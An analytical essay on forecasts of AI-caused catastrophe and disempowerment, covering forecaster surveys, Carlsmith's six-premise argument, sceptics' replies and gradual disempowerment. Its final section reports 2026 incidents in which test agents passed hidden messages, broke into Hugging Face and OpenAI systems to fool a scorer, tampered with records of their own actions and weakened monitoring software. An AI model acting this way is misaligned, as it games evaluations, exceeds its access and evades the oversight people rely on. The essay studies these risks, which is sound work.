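The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds about the risk by 2100. Suppose a sceptic would raise an estimate from 0.1% to 5% if AI systems could copy themselves and evade shutdown by 2030, and a worried expert would lower theirs from 20% to 10% if they could not. Both would then have a reason to watch for the same event. If the sceptic would stay at 0.1% either way, the event would not help settle the argument.

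The Forecasting Research Institute found few such questions that would do much to narrow the disagreement. On average, participants expected one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. Neither side moved substantially towards the other during the project. If participants correctly predicted how their beliefs would change, much of the disagreement will remain in 2030, however AI develops.

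### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall on the 38 tournament questions that had known answers by mid-2025. The best and worst groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain.

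Superforecasters and experts did better on different subjects. Both underestimated AI progress, but the experts were clearly closer. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. These four results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same unexpectedly fast progress lies behind all of them.

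By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, and the experts were again further off.

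In these examples the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which proved right for AI and wrong for climate technology. The experts' better record on AI may therefore reflect expertise, or a general habit of expecting new technology to arrive quickly, which would look like expertise in any field that happened to speed up.

The Institute had hoped to find out whether good short-term forecasters hold a particular view of long-term risk, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Short-term accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' low estimates or the experts' high ones.

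Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, had seemed to favour low estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. Superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure put the risk at 0.088%, and AI experts in the top fifth put it at 0.24%, far below the 3% for AI experts as a whole. But that top fifth of experts was only five people. Superforecasters' higher scores came from predicting other superforecasters, which is not evidence that their forecasts are right. Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

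Simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend, also did better than individual forecasters. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would also predict each year that humanity will survive, and it would be right until the year of an extinction. A good score on such questions is therefore little evidence that a rule or a forecaster can judge the risk of an unprecedented event.

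The next large set of forecasts can be checked in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, superforecasters will have underestimated AI progress again, but that would not show whether AI will kill anyone.

### The expert panel of 2026

The tournament took place before ChatGPT came out. The current forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) explains that the Institute questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. Early results showed wide disagreement among the experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, also found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders'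 warnings about imminent superintelligence.

The ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt with catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, in which over a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Respondents estimated its probability under two assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians for a catastrophe related to AI:

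| By the end of | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The estimates in each column are conditional on one scenario, so neither column gives the experts' overall estimate. If an expert gives the median estimate in both columns, thinks the two scenarios are equally likely and rules out anything in between, their overall estimate for 2100 is 6%. If they are instead nearly sure that progress will be rapid, it is close to 10%.

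Worried and relaxed participants agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how severe a disaster would become. Some expected smaller accidents to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

Experts surveyed in 2026 do not seem more alarmed than those surveyed in 2022. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% without assuming rapid progress, while the LEAP experts put it at 10% even assuming rapid progress. The difference may come from recruitment, since the tournament drew some of its experts from organisations that work on existential risk. Because the two groups were not made up of the same people, the comparison cannot settle whether experts have become less alarmed.

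Respondents thought smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The most commonly expected causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The superforecasters' higher estimate suggests that they don't dismiss all concerns about AI.

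This question allows a rough comparison with the Delphi study. The LEAP experts put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%, and the chance that it comes by 2031, if it happens by 2050, at one in four. Together these imply about a 15% chance by 2031. The Delphi panel, which also used a threshold of $100 billion, gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. The LEAP figure is lower even though it covers all kinds of AI failure and requires only 50 deaths. Either the Delphi experts were more pessimistic or, as some of their comments suggest, they added up many small losses, while the LEAP question asked about one event.

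### Two-thirds of the total risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a catastrophe from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 and a 10% chance of one related to AI. The institute then divided each respondent's forecast for AI by their forecast for all causes. The median share was 67% assuming rapid progress and roughly 30% assuming slow progress.

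Since 10% is two-thirds of 15%, the separate calculation may look unnecessary. But the two methods can give very different results, as three invented respondents show:

| Respondent | Catastrophe related to AI | Catastrophe from any cause | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| B | 2% | 15% | 13% |
| C | 12% | 14% | 86% |
| Median | 10% | 15% | 25% |

The medians of the first two columns are 10% and 15%, the same as in the real survey, and dividing one by the other gives 67%. But the median share is 25%, and only C thinks AI accounts for more than a quarter of the risk. The 10% is A's answer and the 15% is B's, so the division combines one person's estimate of the risk from AI with another's estimate of the total risk. The sound method is to calculate each person's share first and then take the median, as the Institute did. Its result matched the simpler calculation partly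 by luck.

AI's share of the total risk also doesn't measure how large that risk is. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.2% and from all causes at 0.3% gives AI the same two-thirds share as someone who puts them at 10% and 15%. The remaining third covers climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and every other cause.

Respondents disagreed about AI's share of catastrophic risk partly because they classified disasters differently. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. By that reasoning, a nuclear war that began after a faulty computer warning could count as AI-related. Others treated nuclear war and similar dangers as substantial risks that would exist without AI.

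In March 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026).

### What a count of deaths leaves out

LEAP's catastrophe question and both of the tournament's questions about AI would not count a complete loss of human power to AI in which nobody died. By 2100, for example, AI systems could be running the economy, the courts and the armies, with everyone fed and healthy and nobody killed by AI, but with no human deciding anything that matters or able to change that.

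A definition of catastrophe based on deaths can also include disasters in which people keep their power. If terrorists used an AI model to design a virus that killed a billion people, this would count as an AI catastrophe even though the model had obeyed its users. The forecast probability of mass death from AI could therefore be higher or lower than the probability of losing control.

Growiec and Prettner, two economists, show how far the two probabilities can diverge. They ask four questions in order. Will transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrive? If it does, will it take over the most important decisions, with no possibility of human interference? If it takes over, will its goals conflict with human flourishing? And if its goals are good at first, will it fail to correct them when circumstances change? Calling the four probabilities p₁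 to p₄, they calculate the chance of doom, by which they mean extinction or permanent disempowerment, as

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

The first term covers an AI with bad goals from the start, and the second covers an AI whose goals go wrong later. The chance of a takeover is p₁ × p₂.

One example uses the values 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, chosen to reproduce the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of doom. The chance of a takeover is then 2%, about five times as high. In another example, with values of 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the chance of doom is 15% and the chance of a takeover is 80%. These values are illustrations rather than anyone's actual forecast, but they show that someone can expect people to lose control of the world and still give a low estimate of doom.

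The missing cases are takeovers by an AI that serves people well and corrects its own mistakes. Growiec and Prettner call this outcome "cornucopia" and treat it as the best one, and they expect any takeover to be irreversible. It is still disempowerment by the definitions used here. Whether it is also an existential catastrophe depends on how much human self-government matters, which no forecaster can settle.

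Astral Codex Ten suggests, based on the tournament and Metaculus forecasts, that many forecasters expect bad futures without mass death. AI could defeat people but let them go on living in some form, or it could produce a society that is bad to live in. This is a guess, because the tournament had no question about such futures.

LEAP's ninth round came closest to the subject of power, with a question about democracy. An Economist Intelligence Unit index now classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Experts with higher estimates argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. But a few people still rule an authoritarian country, so the question covers the concentration of power among humans, not its loss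 to AI.

The 22 people in the Institute's earlier project answered a broader question about whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%, so most of the gap between them had disappeared. The longer period and the wider definition of harm probably each explain some of this. Even this question would not cover a population that was contented but had no power.

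## Arguments that people could lose power to more capable AI

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines might one day hold "supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing warned that intelligent machines would eventually take control. Vold and Harris (2021) quote both in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* and add that academics wrote little about the idea for many years.

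Writers today give two main arguments that people could lose power to more capable AI. Some argue that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend could take power against people's wishes. Others argue that people could give their power away in small steps, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Anyone who estimates the probability of losing control to AI is partly judging these arguments, although Field found that many AI experts had never heard of some of the central ideas.

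### How misaligned goals could cost people control

The misalignment argument starts from humans' dominance over other animals. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but people decide what happens to them because people are better at planning, learning and cooperating. If AI systems became much better than people at these things, people could end up in the chimpanzees' position. AI Impacts includes this "second species argument" in a list of arguments for AI risk.

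Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finds the comparison between human power over chimpanzees and AI power over humans suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled them. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people choose how to build and train AI.

Carlsmith is more confident that machines can surpass human ability. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip runs about two billion cycles in that time. A supercomputer can also be as large as a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. Speed and size do not make a machine intelligent, but these comparisons suggest that the human brain is nowhere near a physical limit.

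More capable AI would be no threat if it reliably pursued what people want. But developers create modern AI systems by searching for one that scores well on some measure of its behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the goals it acquires. Suppose a company trains an AI to handle complaints by rewarding it for every case it closes. The AI might learn to solve customers' problems, or to wear customers down until they give up. Grey and Segerie call the second result specification gaming, because the system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose.

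The company could discover this by calling a few customers. It would be much harder to catch a system that had learned that people correct misbehaving AI and so behaved well until nobody could correct it. Grey and Segerie call this change in behaviour a treacherous turn.

An AI with an unintended goal could resist people without hating them, even if the goal sounds harmless. Whether the goal is to run a port, cure a disease or sell advertisements, the AI would fail if someone switched it off and would do better with more money and computing power. This tendency of different goals to give an AI the same reasons to avoid shutdown and gain resources is called instrumental convergence. Carlsmith contrasts an AI that resists people with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

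Researchers have also tried to prove mathematically that AI agents would tend to seek power. In a simplified example, an AI can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes in random order, being switched off has a one in ten chance of ranking first, so staying on is the better choice for 90% of possible goals.

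But training does not pick goals at random, and developers can reward a system for accepting shutdown. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems do not establish that artificial agents are likely to seek power. The example supports the weaker conclusion that a system that learned the wrong goal in training would probably have a reason to resist correction.

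The last step is that competition may lead a company to release a system it doubts is safe, because a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written in November 2025 shortly before he joined the AI company, Carlsmith wrote that the only viable justification for trying to develop superintelligence is that someone else might do it anyway. He thinks no developer, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for developing it safely, and that they are relying on the problem turning out to be easy or on less capable AI systems solving it in a hurry.

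### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith's 2021 report, written when he worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, breaks the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.

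Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Chance that it and all earlier premises are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
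| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith has doubts about premise 2 because many specialised systems could do the work between them without any of them making long-term plans. He finds premise 3 the hardest to judge. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. It may be much easier to build one that behaves acceptably in the situations it actually encounters, and training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot.

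A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings, so premise 4 holds only if people respond to them badly. Incidents with AI agents have since become common. Premise 5 is uncertain because a misaligned system that wanted power might not be able to get it. It would need money, computing power and probably human helpers, and it would face people trying to stop it with the help of other AI.

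Carlsmith's first five premises together give a 5.4% chance that people permanently lose power to AI. His sixth premise, that this loss would be catastrophic, lowers the estimate only to 5.1%, because he thinks nearly all such takeovers would be. Unlike Growiec and Prettner, he counts only takeovers by systems with unintended goals.

The total changes in proportion to each premise, so halving any one of them halves the result. These alternatives are invented:

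| Change to the 2021 figures | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Premise 1 raised to 95% | 7.5% |
| Premise 3 raised to 80% | 10.3% |
| Both of these increases | 15.0% |
| Premise 3 lowered to 10% | 1.3% |
| Premises 3 and 5 both lowered to 10% | 0.3% |

Raising premise 1 to 95% is easy to defend today. The AI researchers surveyed in 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better than people by 2042, which is a more demanding condition than Carlsmith's, 28 years before his deadline. The bottom row is close to the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction caused by AI, although they were forecasting a different event by a different date. Someone who expects extremely capable AI can therefore still reach a very low estimate by doubting two later premises.

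Carlsmith ran similar tests with his own low and high figures and got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and he asked readers to treat the numbers as tentative. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. In November 2025 he gave a double-digit percentage chance that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's future. That statement has no deadline and is not tied to the six premises, so it isn't strictly an update of the same estimate.

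Some readers thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was far too low. One commented on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that 5% amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to how Carlsmith divided up the problem. Carlsmith lists things that must go wrong before a catastrophe happens, but one could equally list things that must go right before humanity is safe.

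Even when each answer looks moderate, the estimated chance of disaster can depend heavily on whether people are asked what must go wrong or what must go right. Someone who gives an 80% chance to each of six things that must all go wrong for a disaster to happen arrives at a 26% chance of disaster. If the same person gives an 80% chance to each of six things that must all go right to avoid one, the chance of safety is 26% and the chance of disaster is 74%.

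Carlsmith acknowledges that people hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so adding premises tends to bias the overall estimate downward. A catastrophe could also happen even if some of his premises are false, so 5% is a lower bound given his own figures. But he also sees reasons his estimate could be too high. Most of the people he discusses the subject with are worried about it, and predictions this specific usually turn out wrong.

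### Where sceptics break the chain

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and Goldstein reduce the case for extinction to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either is false. Technical barriers or a ban might stop AI from becoming that powerful. Powerful AI might have goals that keep it from doing harm, or people might be able to detect and disable the dangerous systems. Sceptics tend to expect one of these four outcomes and may agree with the worried side about the others.

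Thorstad has argued against the idea that AI could improve itself explosively, with each version designing a better one faster than the last. His main reason is that improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose the next improvement takes 12 months, and each improvement doubles the speed at which AI does research. If each one needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the following ones take 9 months, then about 7, then 5, and progress accelerates. If each needs three times as much work, they take 18 months and then 27, and progress slows down. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

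Slower progress would weaken the misalignment argument without refuting it. Carlsmith does not assume explosive self-improvement, but he thinks rapid progress would leave less time to learn from failures. If Thorstad is right, premise 5 is less likely. Lowering its probability from 40% to 20%, for example, would reduce the overall probability to 2.6%.

Another objection is that powerful AI will spread slowly even if developers invent it quickly. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies first have to turn new methods into products and people then have to change how they work. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In the future they describe,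 controlling AI makes up a growing share of people's jobs. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. The latest version of their position also allows for very fast technical progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find safe ways to shorten them.

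They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and test for it. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, but in their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, and a single early result will not stay informative for long.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome but give no probabilities. Someone could therefore agree with them about the most likely future and still give Carlsmith's scenario a 5% chance. Their main disagreement with Carlsmith is over incentives. They think organisations slow the use of AI, while he expects some developers to skip precautions that cost money or reduce performance, and others to do the same to keep up. Slow adoption and skipped precautions both happen with other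 technologies, often in the same industry.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, believes people can build controllable AI. He has proposed "objective-driven" systems, designed so that they could act only to complete objectives people set, within built-in guardrails. In August 2025 he said the most important guardrails were empathy and submission to humans.

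If this worked as LeCun intends, premise 3 would be false. But today's leading systems are not built this way, and somebody would have to show that guardrails such as empathy can be built into a machine. Carlsmith's 2025 essay offers a partial reply, though he was not writing about LeCun. He thinks it is probably easy to write a rule that forbids AI to take over the world, but hard to build AI that obeys it. A safe design also protects people only if the developers who matter adopt it, even when a riskier one performs better.

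People have restrained technologies before, which gives some hope that they could do so with AI. Countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after several high-profile accidents, and scientists have refrained from cloning humans. Carlsmith accepts that frightening failures of AI could lead to recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on certain systems. But he worries that these measures would come too late if progress were very fast, or that people would fix individual systems without changing the incentives.

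Other critics complain that the discussion is one-sided. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that advanced AI is far more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, for example by helping scientists develop vaccines or deal with an asteroid. This is a good reason to want advanced AI but a weaker reason to build it quickly, since the benefits depend on AI continuing to do what people ask. Carlsmith does not think the benefits currently justify the risk of building superintelligence.

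AI Impacts also lists the counterargument that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations. They are more capable than any individual, pursue goals that can conflict with human welfare and compete for power, yet hardly anyone calls them an existential risk. Carlsmith answers that corporations consist of people, whose abilities limit what a corporation can do and whose values guide it. The case for gradual disempowerment starts from the possibility that corporations might no longer consist of people.

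### Losing influence without a revolt

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because these systems depend on them. People influence the systems openly by voting, striking, protesting or choosing what to buy, but also just by being needed. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so businesses need people as workers and customers. The influence people have from being needed is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

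Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to illustrate how well the economy serves people. Anyone in a rich country can buy a cup because thousands of strangers earn a living by growing, shipping and serving it, and the buyer earns money too.

In the economic argument, a coffee chain replaces its buyers, managers and finally its baristas with AI and robots, because rivals that have already done so charge less. A barista who loses her job cannot find another, because AI is better at other jobs too. She has less to spend and can no longer strike. The chain gradually turns to customers who still have money, such as companies that build data centres.

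States tax people's wages and need them as soldiers, police officers and clerks. If AI replaced human workers, a state could tax AI companies instead and pay its citizens a monthly benefit. They could still vote, but the government would no longer depend on their work, and police machines would not refuse an order to break up a protest. If the government cut the benefit, citizens would have little to bargain with.

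AI could also change culture. A worker who once heard about politics from colleagues, and might have started a campaign with them, could instead have AI systems choose her news, write most of what she reads and keep her company in the evenings. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That limit disappears if AI systems can pass ideas on by themselves. The view that AI's growing role is fair may become popular simply because the companies that profit from it can pay for more persuasive messages.

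These changes reinforce one another. The chain's profits pay for lobbying against rules that would require human staff, and laxer rules increase the profits.

Using one system to fix another may only move the problem. If the state shares out the wealth that AI creates, people no longer starve for lack of jobs, but they become dependent on the state just as it needs them less. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden.

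Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher outcome. In the milder one, people live comfortably and may have less crime, less corruption and better public services, but they have hardly any influence. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some necessities become unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability for either outcome, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. This is one person's judgement, and few published estimates are as high.

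### Whether people would let it happen

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not stop the loss of power even if they noticed it, because each step benefits somebody and a country that refuses the benefits could fall behind countries that accept them. They do not consider the outcome inevitable, and they propose measures such as laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own. But they expect companies to have strong incentives to get around such rules, and admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it.

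Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption seems weaker here than against a sudden takeover, because a gradual loss of power does not depend on speed and could take 50 years. But slow change gives voters several elections to react, and people have used such time before, for example to win limits on working hours after the first factories opened. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to move into jobs supervising AI, where they would still be needed. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this because AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to check its work.

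People might not keep their influence by owning the machines through shares or pension funds. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats were rich when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats did not starve, and many kept their estates, so the comparison makes relative decline plausible without showing that owners end up with nothing.

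The evidence about states comes mostly from countries that depend on oil revenue, where governments need less tax from their citizens and often listen to them less. Norway is an exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. But its government still needed Norwegians to run its schools, courts and army. If AI did these jobs too, existing democracies would face a challenge that oil wealth has never posed.

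A newer critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption deserves a defence, because the loss of power could itself interrupt AI progress. Mass unemployment could reduce the spending that pays for new data centres, or bring to power a government that closes them. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that AI companies can increasingly trade with one another. But those companies would still need electricity, land and permits, which people control at the start.

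Gradual change could also end abruptly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" risk, where a takeover by powerful AI causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one, where smaller disruptions weaken society until it crosses a critical threshold. In the accumulative case, the trigger might be a cyberattack or financial crisis that a healthier society would have survived. An expert who expects this might answer in a survey that a cyberattack caused the catastrophe, even though humans had lost influence first.

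### Why losing power could be existential when nobody dies

Carlsmith, who roughly follows Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, put 95% on his sixth premise, that permanent human disempowerment by AI would be one. If people permanently lose power, everything afterwards depends on the goals of the systems in charge. Suppose those systems keep everyone healthy but do not let people have children, travel or practise a religion. People could not change this. Kulveit and colleagues would count even a prosperous version of this future as an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct the world's resources towards their own ends.

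A person can reject premise 6 by being optimistic about what the AI systems would do with their power. Carlsmith thinks it is a mistake to base this optimism on the idea that any sufficiently intelligent being comes to see what is right and acts on it. If someone programs an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, but won't make it try to win or relieve poverty. He takes other grounds for optimism more seriously, such as the chance that the systems would share some human values or have good lives of their own.

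Perhaps people should also hand over some decisions. If AI judges turned out to be fairer and AI officials less corrupt, insisting on human ones would harm the people whom human judges and officials treat badly. Carlsmith goes further and says that sharing power with AI may ultimately be right, especially if the AI is conscious and cooperative. Such systems might even have a just claim to political rights. He objects to people losing power by accident, before they understand the choice.

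Whether people can reverse a handover of decisions to AI matters more than how many decisions it covers. A city that lets AI control its traffic lights can go back to timers and accept more congestion. A state that has run its army, courts and tax office on AI for 30 years may still have the legal right to take them back but nobody left who can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect this loss of skill to begin early, because few people will train for a job that they think AI will soon take. A handover could therefore become irreversible before anyone decides to make it permanent.

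### What survey respondents think would go wrong

The reasons experts give in surveys often match particular steps in these arguments. In Field's survey, experts who regard AI as a controllable tool doubt that it will have plans of its own, which Carlsmith's premises require. In the Persuasion Tournament, forecasters with low estimates in effect rejected premises 4 and 5, while the worried ones expected people to hand critical systems over to AI, which Kulveit and colleagues also expect. Some of the Delphi panel's comments about dependence on AI agents are closer to gradual disempowerment than to a takeover.

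*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, published in 2021, asked about such routes directly. The organisers wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely it was that each of five scenarios had brought it about:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
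- Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically, and people die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence.
- Developments in AI lead to or worsen a war between humans.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median probabilities for the five scenarios, assuming an AI catastrophe occurs, were all between 10% and 12.5%. The median for "other scenarios" was 20%, and most of those that respondents described had never been published. The median respondent gave the three scenarios with misaligned AI a combined probability of 50%. A researcher who accepted that figure and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% would see a 5% chance of one caused by misaligned AI and a 5% chance of one caused by war, misuse or anything else.

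The third scenario is closest to gradual disempowerment, and respondents found it about as likely as a takeover by a single system. So a slow loss of influence already had support among specialists as a scenario more than four years before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability of a takeover by a single hostile system. They may have come to doubt that scenario, or to think that something else would happen first.

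The respondents disagreed, although the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. This makes it hard to say what experts as a group expect, even when they all assume the same catastrophe.

The survey also had a problem with its definition, which counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. One reader commented that this includes a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented. The organisers said they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear. Some respondents may therefore have counted disasters caused by a lack of AI, while others counted only those that AI caused.

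Respondents' median confidence in their answers was low, at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one would be about the odds of a fair die). This was even though they worked professionally on AI risk and had been told to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

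## What the observed behaviour of AI systems adds

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, and a few days later it reported that two agents had weakened the software that monitors for such behaviour.

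The misalignment argument requires AI systems to have goals their makers did not intend, to resist correction and to be capable enough to act on those goals. For people to lose power permanently, the systems must also gain power worldwide and keep it. The incidents of 2026 provide evidence about goals, resistance and capability, but almost none about permanence or global scale.

### The July breach

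OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to break into a piece of software in a prescribed way and retrieve a hidden code. The company meant to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store, and then found a way onto the internet.

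Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three work for the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research and took no payment from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems.

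People were slow to recognise what the agents were doing. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July. A team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know how important that observation was.

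The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had a task that was impossible to complete in the prescribed way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could fool it. Most had already obtained the hidden code by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check their method. The scorer did not check it, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

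This is strong evidence that AI agents can pursue goals their makers did not intend and can act on them outside the laboratory. It is also a small example of instrumental convergence. Even an agent whose only goal is to pass a test can benefit from passwords, computers and allies, and OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect these for the group. Other agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical, but at its height more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined in.

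The evidence on resistance to oversight is mixed. At least a fifth of the agents the investigators studied showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small tests. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scorer, not people. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, some agents noted the loss and waited for access to return. Others spent the following days working their way into OpenAI's systems, until staff began shutting down the tests on 19 July.

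The breach therefore does not affect the last steps of the argument. The agents lost their access within days of people finding out, and the damage was far below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Carlsmith did expect smaller failures to come first as warnings, and OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot".

### The 19 published cases

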